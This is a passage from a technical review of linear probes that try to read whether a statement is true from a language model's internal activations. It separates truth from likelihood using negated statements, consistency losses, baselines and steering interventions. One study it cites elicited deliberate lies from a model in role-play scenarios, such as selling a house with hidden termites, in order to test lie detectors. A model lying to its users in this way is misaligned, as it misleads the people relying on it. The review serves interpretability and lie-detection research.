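| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
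| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The probe improved while the model was still memorising facts, so the phases overlapped. The researchers found no evidence that layer normalisation itself separated true from false statements in Pythia, where the signal built up over many layers. The one-layer model therefore shows why training could produce a truth direction and one way to compute it, but large models probably compute it differently.

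Whatever the mechanism, learning to predict text may encourage a model to represent truth separately from likelihood. The probability of "bird" after "A robin is not a" reflects how likely that word is to come next. Once the sentence is complete, whether it is true can help predict the text that follows. A model can therefore give a false ending a high probability and still represent the finished sentence as false.

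The artificial examples do not show that models take this further step, because the true attribute in each example is also the one that most often follows its subject. The direction that separates "France, Paris" from "France, Rome" could equally reflect how surprising the last word was. Ordinary text also contains statements that are true but unexpected, such as "Paris is not in Japan". A model that only tracked surprise would treat such a statement as a sign that the text is unreliable and would predict the next statement less well. How strongly training favours tracking truth over surprise should therefore depend on how often the training text contains statements that are true but unexpected, or false but expected.

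## Negated statements as a test of truth probes

Early truth probes worked well on affirmative statements, where the true statements are mostly also the likely ones. When researchers tested the probes on negated statements, many scored false statements higher than true ones. A probe that gives likelihood more weight than truth would make the same error.

### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe on the activations of OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook. They used 6,084 statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", on six topics. The probe was a small neural network, which can combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning about one subject.

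In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt this probe for a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and got accuracies between 69% and 88% on the same six topics.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need statements labeled as true or false. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and looks for a probe whose outputs are logically consistent. The probe gives each statement a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the number for the affirmative statement and p⁻ the number for the negated one, the loss for the pair is

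(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The left-hand term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the right-hand term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither number is close to 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001.

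This loss also penalizes a probe that depends only on likelihood when a statement and its negation are equally likely, as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are in the table of Paris sentences. Such a probe would give both sentences the same number, so its loss could not fall below 0.2, which it reaches when both numbers are 0.4.

But the loss doesn't measure truth either. A probe that gives 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one has zero loss but only 50% accuracy. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations for affirmative and negated statements separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Their probes were often more than 80% accurate, but only 62.1% accurate for GPT-J, the only model in their study built like GPT.

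Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on simple statements and their negations. The loss was close to zero, but the accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer of LLaMA-30B, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones. It had mostly learned to detect "not", despite the normalisation. This probe had a hidden layer. A linear probe could not have separated the two groups so cleanly, because normalisation makes its average score the same for both before the scores are converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

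Even with better normalisation, consistency alone can't distinguish truth from other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1.

### Why a score below chance matters

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested the supervised probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used three late layers of the 60-layer model. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

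| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| The same, with negated company statements added to the training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, affirmative | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| The same, with negated facts added to the training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

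An accuracy of 50% on negated statements would be hard to interpret. The activations might contain no information about whether these statements are true. Or "not" might push every score below the threshold, so that the probe classifies all of them as false even though it still scores the true ones higher.

An accuracy of 37% rules out both explanations. In a balanced set, accuracy falls below 50% only if more false statements than true ones score above the threshold. Shifting all the scores by the same amount can't cause that if the true statements rank higher. The probe must therefore respond to something that correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even the 43.1% accuracy for companies, based on about 550 statements, is more than three standard errors below 50%.

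Likelihood and the association between the words both fit this description. But the reversal was incomplete. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated statement right only when it got the affirmative version wrong, which for scientific facts would mean an accuracy of about 18%. The higher accuracies observed could mean that truth contributes to the score, or just that "not" shifts the scores towards one side. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations, because a uniform shift doesn't change it.

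Adding negated statements to the training data raised accuracy to between 53% and 63%, which is still poor given that the training data now also included affirmative versions of the test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. This feature could be, for example, "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Testing on negated statements can reveal that a probe tracks the first of these, but not that it tracks the second.

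### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true statements whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements. With "not", it points the opposite way, towards the false ones. The activations for a statement are approximately

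μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for its dataset (one topic and polarity), τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and *p* is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. True and false affirmative statements then differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and negated ones by 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up a mixture of both directions. If t_P dominates the mixture, the probe gets negated statements backwards.

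This is the earlier formula for truth and likelihood in a different notation. The product τ·p is +1 for the two sentences about France and −1 for the two about Japan, the same as the likelihood values in that table. So a likelihood signal would appear along t_P. But t_P could also encode whether the city and the country belong together, because these statements don't separate that from likelihood.

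True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", differed only along t_G. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model treats these comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated. Another possible reason is that no particular number is expected after "Fifty-one is smaller than", so true and false comparisons may be about equally likely.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using six topics and leaving one out for testing. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative statements but misclassified almost all negated ones.

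The success of a single linear direction on both kinds of statement is evidence that the model has already combined whether the city and country match with whether the statement contains "not". If the activations contained only those two pieces of information separately, no linear score could rank both true Paris sentences above both false ones, just as none can in the one-layer model before layer normalisation. The result of the combination is truth, or something that agrees with truth in these statements, such as common belief.

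Bürger and colleagues used these directions to build a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It scores a statement along t_G and adjusts the threshold using a separate direction that runs from negated to affirmative statements. The table compares its accuracy with that of two other methods. All three were trained on affirmative and negated statements.

| Method | New topics | Statements joined by "and" or "or" | Lies in role-play |
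|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 75.1% | 95% |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.2% | 79% |
| CCS | 82.3% | 69.7% | 73% |

Logistic regression did as well as TTPD on new topics, so including negated statements in training seems to matter more there than the choice of method. For the last column, the model played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. One of the researchers sorted its replies by hand and identified 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies.

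Statements joined by "and" or "or" are harder to classify, but they don't separate truth from likelihood. An "and" statement is true only if both endings are expected, and an "or" statement is false only if both are unexpected. In both cases, a probe that added up the likelihoods would rank every true statement above every false one.

Two directions may not fully describe how the activations differ between true and false statements. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, apparently by using features that correlate with truth only within that topic. The formula also treats true and false as exact opposites, which is unavoidable if a balanced dataset contains only those two classes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 16 models have separate directions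 for "is true" and "is false", and that these are not exact opposites.

### Larger models and later layers

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and argue that the failure on negated statements comes from the language model rather than the probe. To test this, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

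| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and the choice of probe made little difference for them. But the criterion is lenient, because a probe passes if truth even slightly outweighs whatever reverses under negation. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58 on one topic, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. Pretraining must therefore have created the direction, but this control can't show whether the direction represents truth or likelihood, since a random network has learned neither.

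Each of these results comes from one layer per model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer and found that a probe's performance on negated statements depends on the layer. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means it ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

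Over the same layers, t_G overtook t_P in the share of truth-related variation it accounted for. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed in a closely related model, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G's share was larger and t_P's was declining. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional pattern as a transitional stage in the model's processing.

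Their claim that probes in early layers mainly capture the statement's polarity can't be quite right, because a probe that detected only "not" would give all affirmative statements the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones means that the probe detects whether the city and country match. According to Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3.1 marks a word as negated by the fourth layer. If the same holds for this version, the model registers "not" well before combining it with the fact.

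This order loosely resembles the EEG results, in which the N400 to bare negated statements responded to the mismatching word and only later signals depended on whether the statement was true. But this does not show that readers process such sentences in the same two steps, because expectation explains the N400 results better.

The transition also complicates Bao and colleagues' comparison of models. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layers 12 and 13, where the two directions are about equally strong, so it is unsurprising that the probes worked on only some topics. Some of the differences between models may depend on how far each was through the transition at the chosen layer. But depth can't explain everything, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of LLaMA-30B and still got accuracies below chance. Either that older model never completed the transition, or their probes failed to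 detect it.

### Other tasks and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also trained probes on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation averaged an AUROC of 0.96 across three sets of statements about cities (affirmative, negated, and joined by "and"). Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the figure for negated statements must have been at least about 0.87. A probe that mainly followed likelihood would have scored false negated statements above true ones. Equations and city names have almost no words in common, so the result is good evidence for a signal more general than word association.

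The same general signal was missing in harder tasks. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. With two cities, the model can probably check each fact without counting. Even probes trained on the task itself did worse when the list contained three or more cities. A probe that handles "not" can therefore still fail to detect whether a statement is true when checking it requires intermediate results.

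A probe that passes the negation test with one prompt may fail it with another. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the instruction. Probes trained without the instruction lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when tested with it, on both affirmative and negated statements. Prompts of the same length that did not ask for a judgment had a smaller effect.

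### When the model's answers disagree with the probe

A model may contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared linear probes with models' own answers, using six base models and their further-trained versions. One test used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The task was to classify each statement as true or false.

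Two of the base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, almost always answered "False". To allow for this bias, Laubrock ranked the statements by how probable "True" was relative to "False". The table shows the resulting sensitivity scores converted to AUROC. "Fine-tuned" means supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model learns to imitate example dialogues.

| | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Apertus, base | Apertus, fine-tuned |
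|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| The model's answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The probes trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly in both base models. The models' answers reflected this information only weakly in OLMo 2, and in Apertus they ranked false statements above true ones. Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of negated statements but did not express it properly.

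The perfect scores support only part of that conclusion. A negated statement is true exactly when its city and country don't belong together, so on negated statements alone, a probe could reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting mismatches, without any information about the effect of "not". The low scores of the probes trained on affirmative statements suggest that the base models' activations did contain a strong mismatch signal. These activations clearly encoded the geographical facts, but the models may not have combined those facts with the negation. Testing a single linear probe on affirmative and negated statements together would help show whether they did.

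After fine-tuning, the probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones in the right order, though only moderately well in OLMo 2. This result is better evidence for a shared truth direction than the perfect scores. Laubrock suggests that the base models' answers depended on whether the city and country matched, but did not test this statement by statement. This explanation fits Apertus better than OLMo 2, because the base OLMo 2 model's answers were mostly in the right order even though the probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones in reverse.

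To locate the improvement, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other. The improvement depended mainly on layers 9 to 16 of 32, roughly where Poulis and colleagues saw t_G overtake t_P in a different model. Laubrock then copied activations from the fine-tuned version into the base version. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 activations for the words in the statement produced 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement itself. In Apertus, the same procedure produced at most 23%, and activations for the words after the statement mattered more.

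Not every base model had this problem. Those of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already judged the negated statements perfectly before any fine-tuning.

### How much likelihood can remain

If a probe trained only on affirmative statements also ranks negated ones correctly, the direction it learned depends more on truth than on likelihood (a > b in the earlier notation). If the training data included negated statements, the same result shows that the activations contain such a direction, but not that a probe trained only on affirmative statements would have found it.

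*b* does not have to be zero in either case. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, for example, the affirmative Paris sentences score 3 and −3, and the negated ones score 1 and −1. AUROC is 1 for each kind and for all four sentences together, even though the score gives likelihood half as much weight as truth.

Unlike AUROC, the average scores show that the gap between true and false statements is 2(a + b) = 6 for affirmative sentences and 2(a − b) = 2 for negated ones. The difference between these gaps, divided by their sum, equals b/a, which is 0.5 in this example. For real statements this ratio is only a rough estimate of b/a, because the truth signal may itself be weaker after "not", which would also narrow the gap.

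The remaining weight on likelihood can cause errors when likelihood varies more than it does in the test. A true statement scores 2a − b·d more than a false one, where *d* is the amount by which the false statement is more likely. In the negated Paris sentences, *d* is 2. With a = 2 and b = 1, the probe ranks a pair wrongly once *d* exceeds 4.

The test is also weaker if negation doesn't make the false ending more likely. Suppose half of the true negated statements are expected and half are unexpected, and the same holds for the false ones. A probe with b > a > 0 would then have an AUROC of 0.75 instead of 0, and would appear to pass even though its score depends more on likelihood than on truth. To interpret a good result, researchers therefore need to know how likely the negated statements are according to the model.

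## Likelihood as a rival explanation and as a baseline

Tests with negated statements can show that a probe tracks something other than truth, but not that it tracks likelihood. Marks and Tegmark were the first to test likelihood directly. They measured how closely likelihood agreed with truth in their datasets, trained probes on likelihood instead of truth, and checked how well those probes classified true and false statements.

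### How well likelihood predicts truth

The datasets include 1,496 statements about cities, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and 354 translations, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". Each set also has a version with "not". For all four sets, Marks and Tegmark correlated truth with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement.

These correlations give a rough idea of how accurate a classifier could be if it used only likelihood. Suppose that the log probabilities of true and false statements each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the classifier labels the more likely half of the statements true. If the correlation is *r*, its accuracy is

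Φ(r / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability | Estimated accuracy from likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 | 21% |
| Translations | 0.95 | over 99% |
| Translations, negated | −0.89 | 3% |

A probe that detected only likelihood could therefore classify nearly all the affirmative statements correctly but would get nearly every negated translation wrong. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated translations would remove almost all of the confound, because the two correlations add up to only 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the cities.

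In number comparisons, truth and likelihood are almost uncorrelated. LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", although only the second is true. These comparisons are useful for training a probe because it can't learn to classify them by likelihood.

### Probes trained on likely and unlikely text

To test a probe trained only on likelihood, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely". They used LLaMA-13B to generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each ending with either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. The passages could be about anything, and include the opening of a market report on knitted sweaters and a programmer's question about a software update. Most state no fact that could be true or false, so a probe trained to distinguish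 the two kinds of ending can't learn to detect truth from them.

Probes trained on these passages did clearly better than chance on the affirmative city statements but poorly on number comparisons. They did worse than chance on negated statements, where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly encode information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

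The poor results on number comparisons are weak support for this conclusion, because the probes might not carry over from rambling passages to short statements. The probes read the activations at the surprising token in the passages, but at the full stop, one position later, in the statements. However, a probe that failed to carry over would also be right about half the time on negated statements, and these probes scored below chance on them, as a likelihood probe should.

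The experiment therefore shows that a likelihood probe is not a truth probe. It doesn't show that truth probes ignore likelihood.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, trained probes on the "likely" dataset using two kinds of internal signal from Llama-3.1-8B. They counted better performance on true and false statements as a point in favour of their new signal. By Marks and Tegmark's reasoning, such a result could equally mean that the new signal separates truth from likelihood less well.

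### Why the directions disagree

In the middle layers of LLaMA-13B, the direction that separates true from false city statements is roughly perpendicular to the one for negated city statements. Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations:

- The model has no truth direction. It represents other properties, such as the sizes of numbers or the association between a city and its country, and each happens to match truth in some datasets.
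- The model represents truth separately for each type of statement.
- The model has a general truth direction, but also represents other properties whose correlation with truth changes from one dataset to another.

They favour the general truth direction, and the change in the angle between the two directions across layers supports this view. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions are opposite in early layers, then become perpendicular, and finally line up. In the older LLaMA-13B, layer 6 shows no clear separation, and the directions are opposite at layer 8 and perpendicular at layer 10.

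The notation from the Paris sentences, with truth along *u* and likelihood along *v*, explains this sequence. Affirmative statements separate along u + v and negated ones along u − v. When *u* and *v* are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is

(|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²)

When there is no truth signal, the cosine is −1 and the directions are opposite. The cosine rises to 0, a right angle, when truth and likelihood are equally strong, and approaches 1 as truth comes to dominate. A right angle can therefore arise without separate truth features for affirmative and negated statements, and separate features would not explain why the directions start out opposite and later align.

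However, the angles cannot show that *v* is likelihood. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early feature may be something like "close association" between the words.

### Ruling out the wording

Probes trained only on number comparisons were at least 92% accurate on Spanish translations with every training method. This is hard to explain if there is no truth direction. A property other than truth would have to match truth in both datasets, and neither the size of a number nor the association between a word and its translation does.

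A probe might still have learned patterns in the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* tests this with a "floor", the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the text. The classifier counts single words, pairs of words and sequences of two to four characters, and is trained on the same labeled statements as the probe. It uses no language model, so its only information about geography or Spanish comes from those statements.

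For the city statements, the floor was 46%, about chance, partly because Marks and Tegmark drew each false country as often as it occurred in the true statements, so that a statement ending in, say, "China" would not usually be true. For number comparisons, the floor was 97% to 99%, because a classifier can learn from the wording alone that a statement beginning "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe's high accuracy on the comparisons it was trained on is therefore very weak evidence that it detects truth.

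The comparison between datasets is more informative. The table shows the accuracy of the wording-only classifier and of the published difference-of-means probes on two sizes of LLaMA-2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Translations, negated | 50% | 96% | 99% |
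| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the top two rows, the wording is no help and the probes are nearly perfect. The report on these floors also expresses results as a share of the headroom, which is the distance between the floor and a perfect score. For the probes trained on number comparisons, that share is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%.

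The 35% in the third row arises because the negated set repeats every city and country from the affirmative set with the label reversed, so any pair that the classifier memorised counts against it. An activation probe that memorised pairs would make the same errors, which might account for a little of the 70B model's poor score. But the probe on the 13B model reached 75% with the same statements, and the earlier results on layers suggest that the 70B score may also be poor because the activations come from a layer where likelihood or association still outweighs truth.

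Beating a wording-only classifier does not rule out likelihood as the explanation for a probe's accuracy. The classifier learned from at most a few thousand statements and can't link Zagreb to Croatia, whereas a language model's likelihoods reflect such associations. On affirmative city statements, the classifier is at chance, while likelihood alone would be about 95% accurate, so a probe could beat the classifier by a wide margin by tracking likelihood instead of truth.

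Likelihood does not explain the top two rows either. It hardly correlates with truth in number comparisons, so using it would hardly help a probe trained on them. In the two sets of city statements combined, true statements are slightly more likely. A probe that learned to use this difference would get about 3% of the negated translations right, but the actual probes got 96% and 99%. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the probes detect something other than likelihood, and it doesn't depend on the "likely" dataset.

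### Changing the model's answers

If a model uses a truth direction, changing its activations along that direction should change which statements it labels true. Marks and Tegmark gave the models a list of translations, each labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by an unlabeled translation. They then added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the unlabeled translation, or subtracted it, and recorded how the probabilities of the two labels changed.

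In an early experiment with LLaMA-13B, the model labeled true statements "TRUE" with 77% probability before the best intervention and "FALSE" with 89% probability after it. Making the same change at the end of other statements in the list had no effect, so the intervention doesn't simply make the model more inclined to produce a particular label.

The later version of the study measures the effect on a common scale, the normalised indirect effect. Let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements that the intervention is meant to make true, the effect is

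(D(false, changed) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

A value of 0 means the intervention did nothing. At 1, the model labels the changed false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The formula for the opposite change swaps true and false.

The first version of the study reported only the probability differences, from which the same measure can be calculated. Without intervention, *D* was 0.55 for true statements and −0.45 for false ones, a gap of 1. The likelihood direction raised *D* for false statements to 0.23, an effect of 0.68. The table compares the two versions and uses difference-of-means directions for the first.

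| Model and direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, truth | 0.88 | 1.34 |
| LLaMA-13B, likelihood | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, best truth direction | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, likelihood | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A likelihood direction computed by difference of means, from passages about sweaters and software, moved the model more than half of the way from one answer to the other. Marks and Tegmark initially described the effect of likelihood directions as "small and inconsistent". It was inconsistent, since a direction found with logistic regression pushed false statements the wrong way, but the difference-of-means effect was not small. The first version of their paper probably overstates all the effects, because they tried many strengths for each intervention and reported the best, but this one also appeared in the later version.

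In the later version, Marks and Tegmark call training on the "likely" dataset a surprisingly good baseline and suggest that the test material may explain its performance. The interventions used affirmative translations, in which truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95. The labeled examples in the prompt therefore fit the rule "call the likely statements true" almost as well as they fit the intended rule. If the model partly relied on likelihood, changing its internal likelihood signal would change the label. The truth and likelihood directions might also overlap, so that adding one would add some of the other.

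Repeating the experiment with negated translations could help decide between these explanations. The labeled examples would then teach the model to call the less likely statements true. Adding the likelihood direction should push the model towards "FALSE" if it relies on likelihood, but still towards "TRUE" if the directions overlap. For now, the truth directions have a larger effect than the likelihood direction, but the interventions are much weaker evidence against likelihood than the tests on new datasets.

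### Comparing probes with the model's own answers

Likelihood is also a baseline. If a model's output already shows whether an answer is correct, a probe that does no better adds little practical value. Whether activations contain information beyond the output is a separate question from whether a probe confuses truth with likelihood, partly because "output" has several meanings. It can mean the likelihood of a whole statement, the probability of an answer to a question, or the probability of the word "true" when someone asks the model to judge a statement. Only the first is the confound discussed so far. The probability of "true" already reflects the model's judgment of the statement, so a probe that only matches it may still be detecting truth.

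In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined why probes were often more accurate than outputs. Some researchers had taken the difference as a sign that models "lie", because the activations seemed to contain correct answers that the models didn't give. Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three datasets. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, SciQ has science questions with one right and one wrong option, and CREAK has true and false claims. The linear probes read the last layer's activations at the end of the question and answer. The table shows the accuracy for GPT-J.

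| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

The probes were more accurate on every dataset, but confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. Most disagreements occurred when either the probe or the output was uncertain. The probes were also better calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe three patterns:

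- In "confabulation", the model gives a wrong answer with confidence while the probe is unsure.
- In "heterogeneity", the probe and the output each do better on different questions.
- In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues use this word only because earlier researchers did, and do not mean that the model intends to mislead.

Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many in which the probe was wrong. The model's own accuracy on CREAK was about chance, so the prompt may have failed to get the model to do the task. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could change the CREAK results substantially.

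The comparison also favoured the probes because they learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs, its output was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was still ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Much of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore only reflect training on the task.

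Averaging the probe and the output improved accuracy on SciQ by nearly as much as using the probe had. Liu and colleagues infer that the activations contain some information that a linear probe can't extract. The position of the probed activations may also matter. A model computes the probability of each word in an answer from activations before that word, and the activations after the answer may not preserve those probabilities.

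### A result that depended on the baseline

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) at first reported a large advantage for activations. They took 50 questions, each with one correct and several wrong answers. For each question, they subtracted the average activations after the wrong answers from the activations after the correct one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then answered new questions by choosing the option whose activations lay furthest along it.

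Subtracting the wrong answers was important. Comparing each correct answer with an empty one instead produced a direction that mostly showed whether the text contained an answer at all, and it was less accurate than the model's output. The table gives the results for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Log probability of each answer | Direction from correct and empty answers | Direction from correct and wrong answers |
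|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the advantage over log probability reached 32 percentage points on factual questions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the models had more information about correctness in their activations than they used in their outputs.

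They have since revised the paper and retitled it *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The new version covers 12 models and uses a stronger baseline, which reads the model's choice among lettered options from its output. The direction did worse than the best such baseline in all 36 comparisons.

The original baseline was weak because it scored every answer by the probability of its words. As with whole statements, long answers and rare words lower that probability whether or not the answer is correct. The model also received the options separately, so it could not compare them as it can when they are listed together with letters. The early result therefore showed that a direction learned from 50 examples outperforms a poor way of reading the output, but it is little evidence about whether the output lacks information.

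The reversal doesn't show that activations lack the information, either. A model computes its choice of letter from its activations, so they must contain any information that the choice reveals. But in the method as first described, the direction scored each answer separately, using activations that could not reflect a comparison with the other options. A fairer test would train the probe on activations from the lettered prompt.

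Armstrong and colleagues note one exception, TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. In the original version, log probability chose the correct answer on TruthfulQA only 28.7% to 39.5% of the time, while a direction learned from 50 of its questions reached 72.1% to 81.2%. This advantage is interesting because a popular falsehood can be more likely than the truth. But the correct answers may also share a style, such as denying what the question assumes, and 50 labeled examples could be enough to learn it. A baseline that uses only wording would help rule this out. Directions learned from ARC-Challenge did not transfer to TruthfulQA, which also makes a general truth signal a less convincing explanation.

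### What activations add to a good baseline

A more direct approach is to train a classifier on the output information, then measure how much adding the activations improves it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this for a Qwen and a Llama model on two tasks. On the first, where the labels depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On the second, which used multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596. All four confidence intervals lay above zero, so the activations added information, but only Llama's gain on multiple choice was reliably larger than 0.02.

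Activations used alone detected errors better in the database task, but they added less there because the baseline was already close to perfect. Just knowing which identifier the question concerned gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. A probe can therefore score highly while adding little to the baseline, and this small contribution doesn't imply that the activations contain little information.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares how well activations and properties of the prompt, such as the usual difficulty of its question category, predict whether the model will answer correctly. The activations improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points overall. They raised it by 3.0 points within one category and lowered it by 2.5 within another. These differences are smaller than the typical variation between test runs.

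According to the study, correctness should be hard to find in a model's activations because it depends partly on facts about the world that the model need not represent. For example, a model that has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia may process "Sydney" much as it would a correct answer. By contrast, a model's activations must reflect whether it will refuse a question, because its own computation determines the outcome.

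Activations can have a larger advantage when the output is a poor summary of what the model has learned. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models trained on activations often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. A few dozen labeled examples were enough, and the advantage held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. But a written answer is a single number, which doesn't show how much probability the model gave to other values. The result therefore shows that activations can contain more information than the text, but not that they contain more than the full set of output probabilities.

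## Contexts that make the false answer likely

Adding "not" to a sentence makes its likely ending false. Researchers can get the same effect by changing only the text before the sentence, which is how the story about a peanut in love reversed the N400. If a language model's prompt contains a dozen wrong answers, the model will probably give another one, even when asked whether 11 is a prime number. The correct answer is still "yes", so a truth probe should score "yes" higher than "no".

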